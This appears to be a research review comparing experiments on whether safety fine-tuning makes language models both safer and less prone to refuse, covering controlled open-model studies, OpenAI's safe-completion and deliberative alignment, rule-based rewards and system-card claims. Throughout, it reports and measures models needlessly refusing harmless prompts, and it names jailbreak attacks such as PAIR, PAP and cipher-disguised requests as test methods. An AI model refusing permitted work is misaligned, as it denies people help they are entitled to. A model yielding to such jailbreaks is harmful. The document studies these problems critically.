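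## Experiments that hold the model fixed and vary the safety data

Anyone with an open model can remove the base-model confound by training copies of it on different data and comparing the results. OpenAI did the same for a commercial system with its matched pair for safe-completion training, but outsiders can't repeat it. Most of the open experiments use models of up to eight billion parameters that had already been trained as assistants. In most of these experiments, safety data made the model refuse more harmless requests, though a few recent methods reduced harm with very little loss of helpfulness.

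### Safety data against a compute-matched control

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran one of the cleanest tests in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They used two Meta models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and sampled 64 answers from each model to each of 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes harmful requests disguised as role play or hypothetical questions. They labelled each answer harmful or safe by a vote of three classifiers and kept the prompts that produced both kinds, about 2,400 for each model. They then trained each model to respond to each of those prompts with one of its own safe answers.

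One copy of the model trained on the half of these prompts that most often produced harmful answers, and another trained on a random half. A control copy trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, again with the model's own answers. Two more copies alternated the safety examples with harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as an elaborate role play that ends in an innocent request. This doubled their amount of training, so a larger control was trained for the same amount.

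Figures below are percentages, and lower is better. "Attacks" is the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded. "Disguised" is the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look like attacks, and "plain" is the refusal rate on harmless prompts that don't.

| Training | 8B attacks | 8B disguised | 8B plain | 3B attacks | 3B disguised | 3B plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
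| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Larger control | 13.6 | 30.5 | 5.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

On the 8B model, safety data cut successful attacks from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1% but raised refusals of plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to 32–36%. Further fine-tuning alone doesn't explain these effects, because the control's refusals of plain prompts barely changed and attacks on it became slightly more successful. Further training does explain a small part of the increase in refusals of disguised prompts, which was 10 points in the control and 61 points in the copy trained on the hardest half.

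Mixing in harmless examples cut the 8B model's plain refusals to 14–17%, while successful attacks rose to 5.1–7.9%. The mixed versions are different trade-offs, with fewer needless refusals and more successful attacks, though Gupta and colleagues describe them as strictly better. Every version trained on safety data refused more harmless prompts than the starting model did. On a second set of attacks, the 8B version trained on the mixed random half was slightly less safe than the starting model, at 4.4% against 3.2%. The researchers trained each version with a single seed, and Fraser and colleagues showed how far the choice of seed alone can move a harm score, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

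### How much safety data

An older experiment shows that a small amount of safety data can have a large effect. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) repeated the preference training of Zephyr-7B, an open assistant from 2023. They used the same supervised starting model and the same roughly 62,000 preference pairs, but added 3,808 pairs that favoured a safe answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo over an unsafe one from Zephyr. The new model was safer, but it wrongly refused 40 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (16.0%), up from 7 (2.8%) for the original.

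False refusals rose nearly sixfold compared with Zephyr without the added pairs, which was the best baseline. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the safety gain did not lead to exaggerated caution, because Llama-2-70B-Chat refused 26.8% of the same prompts and GPT-4 refused 13.2%. But those models differ from Zephyr in much more than safety data.

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two assistants with DPO on about 260,000 general examples mixed with either 20,000 or 60,000 safety examples. They also tested their own method, which uses 14,000 selected safety examples and concentrates training on the parts of a response that matter most for safety. The safety scores below are the share of harmless responses to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Capability is average accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

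| Training | Llama 3 8B safety | Llama 3 8B capability | Qwen2 7B safety | Qwen2 7B capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.6 | 67.3 | 65.8 | 79.5 |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 90.3 | 67.3 | 84.7 | 79.3 |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 95.2 | 59.8 | 90.5 | 71.0 |
| New method, 14,000 safety examples | 93.5 | 67.9 | 92.0 | 80.4 |

The first 20,000 examples made both models safer with almost no loss of capability. Tripling the number of examples raised safety by another 5 or 6 points but lowered capability by about 8 points. The capability tests contain few sensitive questions, however, so they could miss much of the over-refusal that XSTest detects.

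### Which harmless examples to add

Developers usually add harmless examples to keep a model from refusing too much, and the choice of examples matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* matches them to the safety data by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents becomes one about opening the cabinet legally. The researchers compared 248 matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from the Alpaca dataset, using a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had largely been removed.

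The starting model refused 5% of Koala's everyday requests. It refused 57.2% after safety training with the Alpaca examples and 21.1% after training with the matched examples, so matching made the increase smaller but did not eliminate it. The reported figures for this model show a rise in refusals on all five harmless test sets, although the researchers write that refusals fell below the starting level.

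The Alpaca baseline also looks weak. The model trained on it refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which is hard to explain after 22,000 ordinary questions and answers unless the training gave them too little weight. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers rewrote the matched prompts to be less like the harmful ones. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%, while successful attacks fell from 8.0% to about 4%, so closer matching made the model more helpful but somewhat less safe.

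López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found similar trade-offs with Qwen3-8B. Training only on refusals of manipulative political requests cut unsafe responses on general harm tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%. Adding harmless examples reversed much of that increase. In one version, replacing another model's answers with Qwen's own cut XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe responses. Adding harmless political prompts that closely resembled the harmful ones cut refusals of similar harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but also lowered refusals of harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%.

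Another dataset contained 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording. Training on it gave better results on both safety and over-refusal than training on harmless examples with answers from another model. But there were only 5,000 examples in the second set, so the difference could be due to the kind of data or the amount.

Rewarding helpfulness directly may not solve the problem either. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reward favoured safe reasoning and safe answers on harmful prompts, and helpfulness on harmless ones. The answers became safe early, but training kept pushing the model to make its reasoning safer, and over-refusal got worse.

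### When ordinary data produces the gain

Training on ordinary data, with no safety examples, can appear to improve both safety and helpfulness. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, attacks succeeded less often against the 3B control than against its starting model (11.8% against 20.1%), and the control refused fewer plain harmless prompts (4.1% against 5.1%). If the training data had included a few safety examples, readers would probably have credited them with the gain. The gain also depends on the choice of tests. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, the control's rate of harmful answers rose from 8.0% to 10.6%. The control also refused more of the disguised harmless prompts.

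Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, report a larger effect. They trained four small assistant models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Training on school mathematics raised Qwen-4B's accuracy from 57.7% to 72.8% and cut its harmful responses from 27.0% to 8.5%. The other three models also got better at mathematics but became slightly more harmful. Qwen-4B started with by far the highest rate of harmful responses, so it had the most room to improve. The researchers didn't test whether the models refused safe prompts, so Qwen-4B may also have become more cautious in general.

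This possibility weakens the claim of a joint gain in *Equilibrate RLHF*. The new method beat the starting models by 0.6 and 0.9 points on capability, but its training data contained about 19 general examples for every safety example. The general data could easily be responsible for the gain, and Tan and colleagues report no model trained on that data alone. More than half of Qwen2's gain came from a single programming test, on which the version trained with 20,000 safety examples and ordinary DPO also improved.

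Comparison with a model trained only on the general data would separate the effects of the general data and the safety data, much as comparison with a helpful-only model separates the effects of instruction training and safety training. The researchers could also match compute by replacing the safety examples with extra general ones.

General data doesn't always help, as a replay baseline in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* shows. Replay means training on general examples alongside new ones so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, with or without 10,000 general ones. Higher scores are better:

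| Training | StrongReject (safety) | IFEval (following instructions) | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| Safety data | 90.5 | 57.3 | 0.8 |
| Safety and general data | 70.4 | 53.4 | 3.5 |

Replay restored factual accuracy but lost much of the safety gain, and the model became worse at following instructions. Anyone who looked only at StrongReject and SimpleQA would see both safety and factual accuracy improve over the starting model.

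The replay run also trained on more tokens, 25.2 million against 4.0 million for safety data alone. If the safety examples were the same length in both runs, general text made up about 84% of the mixture, which may explain why it diluted the safety training so much. A fairer test would match the number of tokens and try several proportions of general text to safety data.

### Models that score as safer because they can't answer

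Fine-tuning can also damage a model so badly that it can no longer give harmful help, which some safety tests would count as an improvement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained models on two datasets with very short answers, ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). Many of the resulting models also answered open-ended safety prompts with a single letter or word. A reply of "B" to a request for help with fraud is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful.

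Qwen-4B's harm score fell from 27.0% to 5.2% after training on BoolQ, while its accuracy on the task rose from 87.2% to 90.1%. Some of this apparent joint gain may have arisen because the model partly lost the ability to write a full answer. That loss wouldn't lower accuracy on BoolQ, where a correct answer needs only one word.

The same damage can make a model look more dangerous. After training on ARC, Qwen-4B scored 48.7% for harm, largely because the classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled many incoherent replies unsafe. Keyword tests can have the same problem. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* counts an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrase, so nonsense would count as harmful compliance.

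Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. Researchers could also sort responses into refusals, usable answers and failures to answer, and include ordinary open-ended questions in the test. A model that has learned to be safe should still answer those questions well.

### Matched experiments that come close to a joint gain

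*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that safety training can be done with little loss of capability. It studies reasoning models, which often lose some of their safety training when they learn to solve harder problems. The method adds an instruction to harmful prompts, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse, and records the model's reasoning and refusal. It also records the model's normal responses to harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 removes any unsafe responses, and the model then trains on the rest without the added instruction.

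The table compares this method with three others on Qwen3-1.7B. Harm is the average rate of harmful responses on three tests, and reasoning is the average accuracy on four math and science tests.

| Training | Harm (lower is better) | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| DirectRefusal: short standard refusals | 26.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
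| SafeChain: a larger model's safe reasoning | 49.6% | 1.6% | 60.9% |
| STAR-1: 1,000 filtered examples from a larger model | 30.6% | 10.8% | 65.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.4% |

ThinkSafe cut harm by more than half. The model refused only two more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and scored half a point lower on reasoning. Both losses are small enough to be noise, though as measured they keep the result from being a Pareto improvement. The method also seems to work on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. In the published results that López-Ávila and colleagues quote, training lowered that model's average harm rate from 26.0% to 5.6%, and the trained model refused 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts.

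There is a mathematical reason to expect little loss. On harmless prompts, the model trains on its own responses, apart from those the filter removes. If the filter accepts a share *α* of responses to a prompt, and each response has a quality score between 0 and 1, then:

|average score of accepted responses − average score of all responses| ≤ 1 − *α*

If the filter accepts 98% of responses, for example, the average quality of the training examples can differ from that of the model's usual responses by at most 0.02. This limit doesn't apply to the finished model, which may learn the examples imperfectly. Because the difference is so small, the examples give the model little chance to become more helpful, so ThinkSafe is better evidence that a model can be made safer with little loss of helpfulness than it is for a negative alignment tax.

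Lee and colleagues could strengthen the result by adding a comparison model trained only on the harmless half of the data. The 3B control in *Self-Mined Hardness* suggests that such training can reduce successful attacks by itself, though by less than the 24-point drop here.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* offers a different approach, called OGPSA. It estimates which changes to the model would affect general ability, using as few as 200 examples each of helpful and truthful responses. It then removes those changes from each safety update:

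new update = safety update − the part that would affect general ability

With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OGPSA scored 72.6 on StrongReject, against 63.6 for ordinary DPO and 44.8 for the starting model. It matched ordinary DPO on following instructions and did better on factual questions, but scored 0.6 points lower on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so it fell just short of a joint gain. With SFT, it scored 3 points lower than ordinary SFT on safety but nearly 6 points higher on following instructions.

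Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA, which adjusts a fine-tuned model's updates to preserve its earlier safety training, sometimes improved both accuracy and safety. On school mathematics, it raised Qwen-4B's accuracy from 72.8% to 79.1% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and cut harmful responses from 8.5% to 6.9%. But when they chose the most accurate version from each method, SafeLoRA improved both measures in only 4 of 16 combinations of model and task. A method with no effect would also improve both about a quarter of the time if errors in the two scores were independent. Harm fell in 11 of the 16, so the evidence that SafeLoRA improves safety is stronger than the evidence that it improves both.

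Safety and helpfulness can also improve together because a system uses more computation to answer. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), one model drafts a response and another suggests improvements. The paper reports that training the two together reduced both unsafe responses and needless refusals. But the two-model arrangement had already reduced both before this training, so comparing the trained system with a single model would overstate the effect of training. Replacing the trained feedback with a standard sentence based on the correct safety and over-refusal labels worked less well, which suggests that detailed advice helped more than identifying the error alone.

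## Laboratory tests that separate the method from the new model

A company that trains its own models can run matched experiments on systems close to its products, which outsiders can't do. OpenAI's safe-completion training is the most useful example because Yuan and colleagues tested it on both a matched pair of research models and two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Nearly all of the helpfulness gain appeared in both comparisons, but a good part of the safety gain appeared only between the products.

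### How safe-completion training works

The older refusal training can make a model's response depend too much on how a request is worded. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the first, which reads like an engineering question, but gave only a one-sentence refusal to the second, which sounds slightly more suspicious.

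Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about a written safety policy before answering. In the first stage, the researchers add the relevant policy to each prompt and record a reasoning model's thinking and response. The model may answer directly, give general guidance without operational details, or decline with a reason and alternatives. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the new model on the remaining examples, so it learns to apply the policy from memory.

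The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a helpfulness score *h* multiplied by a safety score *s* as the reward. A response can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The model therefore earns more from a direct answer only if:

*h*(direct) × *s*(direct) > *h*(indirect) × *s*(indirect)

Suppose, with invented scores, that a refusal with good alternatives gets 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a full answer with a minor violation gets 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. The full answer would earn a higher reward, 0.7 compared with 0.6. The reward discourages severe violations much more than mild ones, and it could encourage some mild ones.

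### The same method in two comparisons

The two research models had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. Yuan and colleagues showed reviewers both models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without naming the models. Three to five reviewers judged each pair. They rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as safe, and chose the more helpful answer or declared a tie. The comparison of o3 with GPT-5 Thinking worked the same way.

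| Human judgments | Controlled, refusal training | Controlled, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged more helpful than the other model in the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness gain was almost the same in both pairs, but the safety gain in the controlled pair was about half to two-thirds as large, depending on the measure. The share of safe answers rose by 3 percentage points instead of 5, and the average rating rose by 0.06 instead of 0.13. Clearly unsafe answers (those rated 0) fell by a third instead of a half.

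The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The product gain in average safety exceeds the controlled gain by about 3.5 standard errors, calculated from the published standard errors and assuming the four averages are independent.

The extra gain seems to come mostly from o3 being a weaker baseline, rather than from GPT-5's greater ability. On average, GPT-5 Thinking scored only 0.02 higher than the controlled safe-completion model, whereas o3 scored 0.05 lower than the controlled refusal-trained model, so o3's lower score accounts for about three-quarters of the extra gain. Reviewers judged the two pairs separately, which makes scores from different pairs less comparable.

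The control made a bigger difference in the automated tests. A grading model given OpenAI's policy judged four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts. In the product comparison, the share of safe answers rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts but stayed about the same on malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. A reader who saw only the product comparison would credit the method with a ten-point gain on malicious prompts that did not appear in the controlled pair.

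The rest of the product gain could come from GPT-5's base model, from other changes in training, or from an interaction between the new method and a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues favour the interaction, suggesting that the method especially suits models like GPT-5. Testing this would require a GPT-5 with refusal training, the missing cell in the two-by-two design.

In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less severe. A grading model more often rated their harm low or negligible and less often moderate or high. The same shift appeared when the researchers counted all answers, safe and unsafe, so it can't be explained alone by extra mild violations, which would lower the share of unsafe answers that were severe without preventing any severe ones. The shift would be expected from the reward, which penalises severe violations most.

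A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled pair, safety was about equal, and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point on the four-point scale. The gains between the two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were again larger. Of the unsafe answers, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's involved moderate or high harm.

### What the controlled pair leaves open

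The research models were closer to o4-mini than to GPT-5, but the refusal-trained one was a reasonable baseline. It was a recent reasoning model with as much safety training as the model it was compared with, unlike the untuned and evasive models used in earlier comparisons.

A more serious problem is that hard refusals get the lowest helpfulness score. OpenAI's earlier paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) defined the ideal response to a criminal request as a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't comply. A model trained to that standard therefore gets the lowest score when it refuses as intended.

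A much simpler change might have achieved nearly as large a gain on malicious prompts as the one reported. If the refusal-trained model had added some safety education to every hard refusal, its score on those prompts would have risen from 1 to 2. Training a third research model to refuse the same requests, but to explain its refusals and offer alternatives, would separate the benefit of better refusals from that of the new reward.

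The automated test also scored helpfulness only on safe answers. Suppose a model refuses eight of ten malicious prompts and fully answers the other two. Its helpfulness score is 1, but it would be 1.6 if the two full answers counted. Excluding dangerous answers makes sense, but it means the two models' averages can cover different prompts. This can't explain the whole helpfulness gain, because the human reviewers compared answers whether or not they were safe and still preferred the new method by 23 points.

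OpenAI also changed its content policy. The old policy on illicit behaviour required a model to refuse any request that sought, or closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. The new one forbids answers that would meaningfully help someone cause harm but allows general information, such as a broad overview of common car theft methods. If the refusal-trained research model learned the old policy, some of the helpfulness gain came from the looser new policy. The two changes are hard to separate because a method that only teaches models to comply or refuse is poorly suited to a rule that allows general answers but forbids detailed ones. Still, a developer could use refusal training with the new policy's threshold, which would provide a useful comparison.

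Finally, all of these prompts concerned sensitive subjects, and much of the gain came from malicious prompts. The experiment is good evidence that safe-completion training makes a model more useful when it can't fully comply, but it gives little reason to expect better help with an ordinary email or programming task.

### Deliberative alignment and o1

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment by comparing products. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also reports that o1 refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. OpenAI called this a Pareto improvement.

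The training starts with a reasoning model that was trained to be helpful without any safety data. The model learns first from examples of reasoning about the policy, then from a reward model that has access to the policy. The safe-completion method, which grew out of this one, uses the same two stages. Earlier methods such as Constitutional AI used written principles to label the training data but did not teach the model the principles.

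The comparison with GPT-4o has a base-model confound, because o1 had learned to reason at length before answering and GPT-4o had not. A model that can work out what a disguised request means might resist more jailbreaks even with ordinary safety training. In one of OpenAI's examples, o1 decodes a request written in a simple cipher, recognises that the user wants help hiding from the police, and refuses. o1 learned the policy it applied through deliberative alignment, but it needed general ability to decode the message. Claude and Gemini differ from o1 in even more ways, since other companies built them.

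OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports separate scores for avoiding unsafe output and complying with benign requests. It compares GPT-4o with three versions of o1, so it has the same base-model confound.

The choice of attacks may also have favoured o1. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed the jailbreaks in these tests for models that did not use the method. Attackers had not yet had time to look for weaknesses in o1's reasoning.

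OpenAI ran ablation studies on the new method. According to the paper's introduction, reproduced in the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3*, supervised training on policy-based reasoning gave the model a strong starting point, and reinforcement learning refined its reasoning about safety. These findings describe what each of the method's two stages contributes. To find out how much deliberative alignment adds to older safety training, OpenAI would need to train two copies of the same helpful-only reasoning model, one with each method, and let both reason for as long as they needed before answering.

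### Deliberative alignment on open models

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this experiment on open models in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They began by changing only the prompt. In one version, they told three models to reason through a long list of safety rules before answering. In another, they gave the models a short general rule and some example cases. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded under PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request.

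| Model | No safety instructions | Detailed rules | Short rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model | 84% | 56% | 48% |

The same instructions made both LLaMA models much easier to attack but made the reasoning model, Deepthought-8B, harder to attack. If reasoning about rules helps mainly models that already reason well, some of o1's advantage over GPT-4o comes from the interaction between the base model and the safety method. Three models are too few to establish this, and Deepthought-8B also started out much less safe than the others. The detailed rules made all three models less helpful on XSTest's safe prompts.

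Jin and colleagues then trained two of the models on 500 harmful requests. One version of each learned to give a standard refusal, another to reason through detailed rules, as in deliberative alignment, and a third to reason from cases. The table adds a second attack, PAP, which rewrites requests to be more persuasive. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
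|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Standard refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning from cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Training the models to reason from detailed rules reduced successful attacks on both, but training on standard refusals reduced them more in all four tests. Standard refusals also made the models much less helpful on safe prompts. Training on cases made the models safer and more helpful than training on rules did, but all three methods left them less helpful than they had been before training.

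This was a limited version of deliberative alignment that left out the reinforcement learning stage and had no harmless requests in its training examples. Earlier experiments had shown that such requests are important for preventing over-refusal. The results show that a small amount of rule-based reasoning data is not enough to reproduce o1's reported Pareto improvement on an 8B model, but OpenAI's full method might do better on the same models.

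To improve on these results, Jin and colleagues developed CADA, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for refusing harmful requests and reasoning well about them, and to penalise it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. They report that CADA makes models safer, reduces over-refusal and preserves their scores on mathematics and general knowledge. The training again focuses on requests that the model should refuse, so lower over-refusal would have to come from better reasoning rather than practice with harmless requests. A reduction relative to the untrained model would be stronger evidence that CADA improves both safety and helpfulness than a reduction relative to other safety methods, because all three versions in the earlier experiment had become less helpful.

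The base model can also limit how much safety training achieves. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model and uses that attribution to make their answers safer. If the base model causes many of the remaining failures, two different base models given the same deliberative alignment could still differ considerably in safety.

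### Rule-Based Rewards

The 2024 study by Mu and colleagues has a better design than OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o because it compares Rule-Based Rewards (RBR) with two baselines. They trained three assistants, each about the size of GPT-4, with the same helpfulness data. The helpful-only baseline had no safety data, the second baseline also learned from answers that human annotators had rated for safety, and the third assistant learned from RBR.

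RBR breaks a safety policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response judges the user". A grading model estimates the probability, *φ*, that each statement is true of a given answer. Training then adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the ordinary helpfulness reward:

total reward = helpfulness reward + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + …

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of different quality to each training prompt. They chose weights that gave better answers a higher total reward. The method needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

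The study reports an F1 score, which combines safety with willingness to answer safe prompts:

F1 = 2 × safety × willingness / (safety + willingness)

RBR had an F1 score of 97.1 and human feedback 91.7. These scores are calculated correctly from the underlying percentages, but the comparison depends heavily on how the study measured safety. The table compares the human evaluation with the study's results on public prompts, for which F1 was calculated for this report in the same way.

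| Training | Human evaluation: safety | Human evaluation: willingness | Human evaluation: F1 | Public prompts: safety | Public prompts: willingness | Public prompts: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 69.3 | 99.5 | 81.7 |
| Human feedback | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 97.6 |
| RBR | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 |

In the human evaluation, the helpful-only model, which had no safety data, got a higher F1 score than the model trained on human safety ratings. About four-fifths of the prompts were safe to answer, so even a model that often complied with harmful requests could avoid disallowed content most of the time. The public safety test used only prompts that a classifier had marked unsafe. On that test, the helpful-only model did much worse, and RBR's lead over human feedback almost disappeared.

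RBR did not beat either alternative on both safety and helpfulness. It answered more safe prompts than the human-feedback model but gave more unsafe answers. On the public prompts, it was much safer than the helpful-only model and equally willing to answer safe requests, but it was slightly less willing in the human evaluation. This is still a good result, because most of the safety improvement came with very little added over-refusal. The three models scored about the same on general tests such as MMLU.

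The first version of the human-feedback baseline refused every safe prompt in the test. Mu and colleagues found that only a third of the safe training prompts included a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model had not learned to penalise needless refusals. They added such an example to every safe prompt and trained the model again. The new version, which they used for all the published comparisons, still refused about 15% of safe prompts in the human evaluation. Since one correction had helped so much, further adjustment might have reduced refusals more. The researchers argue that the difficulty of correcting the baseline is a reason to prefer RBR, because they can correct a faulty rule much faster than they can collect new ratings.

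Results from medium-sized models help separate the effects, but the published table appears to have its safety and over-refusal headings reversed. It lists the human-feedback model as 75.3% safe and 99.3% willing to answer, whereas the text describes that model as very safe and prone to refuse. With the headings swapped, adding RBR to the human-feedback reward raises willingness from 75.3% to 91.7%, which also matches the 16-point cut in over-refusals reported in the text.

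With the headings corrected, reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone raised the supervised helpful-only model's safety from 71.1% to 84.9%, even though the training data contained no safety examples. Mu and colleagues suggest that the data encouraged politeness, which may be related to safety. Adding RBR and its supervised examples brought safety to 94.5%. More than half of the total improvement therefore required no safety data. A study that didn't test reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone could have credited the whole improvement to RBR.

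The best evidence for RBR comes from another medium-sized model, for which the researchers set the weights by hand and made the rules count for much more. It was about as safe as the human-feedback model but refused far fewer safe prompts. Because safety was nearly equal, the lower refusal rate can't simply come from accepting more harm, though it could be partly due to a weak human-feedback baseline.

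## Claims that each new model release is both safer and less prone to refuse

Companies normally compare a new model with the one it replaces and publish the results in a system card or model card, a document describing the company's safety tests. These comparisons sometimes show both fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals. They rarely include a matched pair like OpenAI's, so they can show that one product did better than another but not why.

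### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests safely more often than either earlier model and was more helpful on legitimate ones. It was also less likely to add needless or judgmental caveats.

OpenAI used the latest versions of the older models and tested every model without the external filters that protect the finished product. It also warned that its policies, graders and test data change over time, so scores in older system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. A reader therefore can't add up the gains across system cards to measure how much OpenAI's models have improved over several years.

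Much else changed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described the new model as the most capable it had broadly deployed. It had also changed the mix of pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning, added training against jailbreaks, and built rules for users under 18 into post-training. Any of these changes, or the model's greater general ability, could have contributed to making it both safer and less prone to refuse.

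Developers sometimes release a new model with little change in safety methods. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety approach as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. If such a model scored better on safety, a new safety method would be an unlikely explanation.

### Tests built from older models' mistakes

OpenAI's main safety test for GPT-6 Astra consists of difficult conversations based on real use. The company built it around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses, because those models had nearly reached the top score on earlier tests. Choosing cases this way makes improvements easier to see, but it also favours the new model.

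Suppose that two models are equally safe overall. Researchers collect requests that the old model handled badly and give them to both models. The apparent gain is:

old model's failure rate on its own past failures − new model's failure rate on the same requests

If a test consists of requests that the old model has already failed, and the old model fails again on 80% of them while the new one fails on 60%, the new model appears 20 points safer. The gap arises only because the models have different weaknesses and the researchers looked for the old model's. A test built from the new model's mistakes would favour the old model in the same way.

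It's unclear how much this affected the comparison with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had introduced the test in earlier system cards, so many of the conversations may have come from failures of even older models, which would make the bias against GPT-5.6 smaller.

OpenAI acknowledged the same problem in one of its jailbreak tests. It had instructed other models to write attacks that worked on past GPT models, and said the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps show that GPT-6 Astra had not simply learned to recognise its training attacks, but it doesn't make the test fair to the older models.

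GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate test, where attackers could read a model's answers and change their strategy over several turns. This result is stronger evidence of a real improvement, because each model faced attacks adapted to its own responses.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests don't measure helpfulness, because a model that refused every request would score 100%. The result can support a claim that GPT-6 Astra is both safer and more helpful only alongside a test on harmless requests.

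### Better products and better methods

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with GPT-6 Astra, claims the Pareto improvement for the new model without crediting it to any particular method. The claim is about a product, so the right test is to compare that product with its predecessor.

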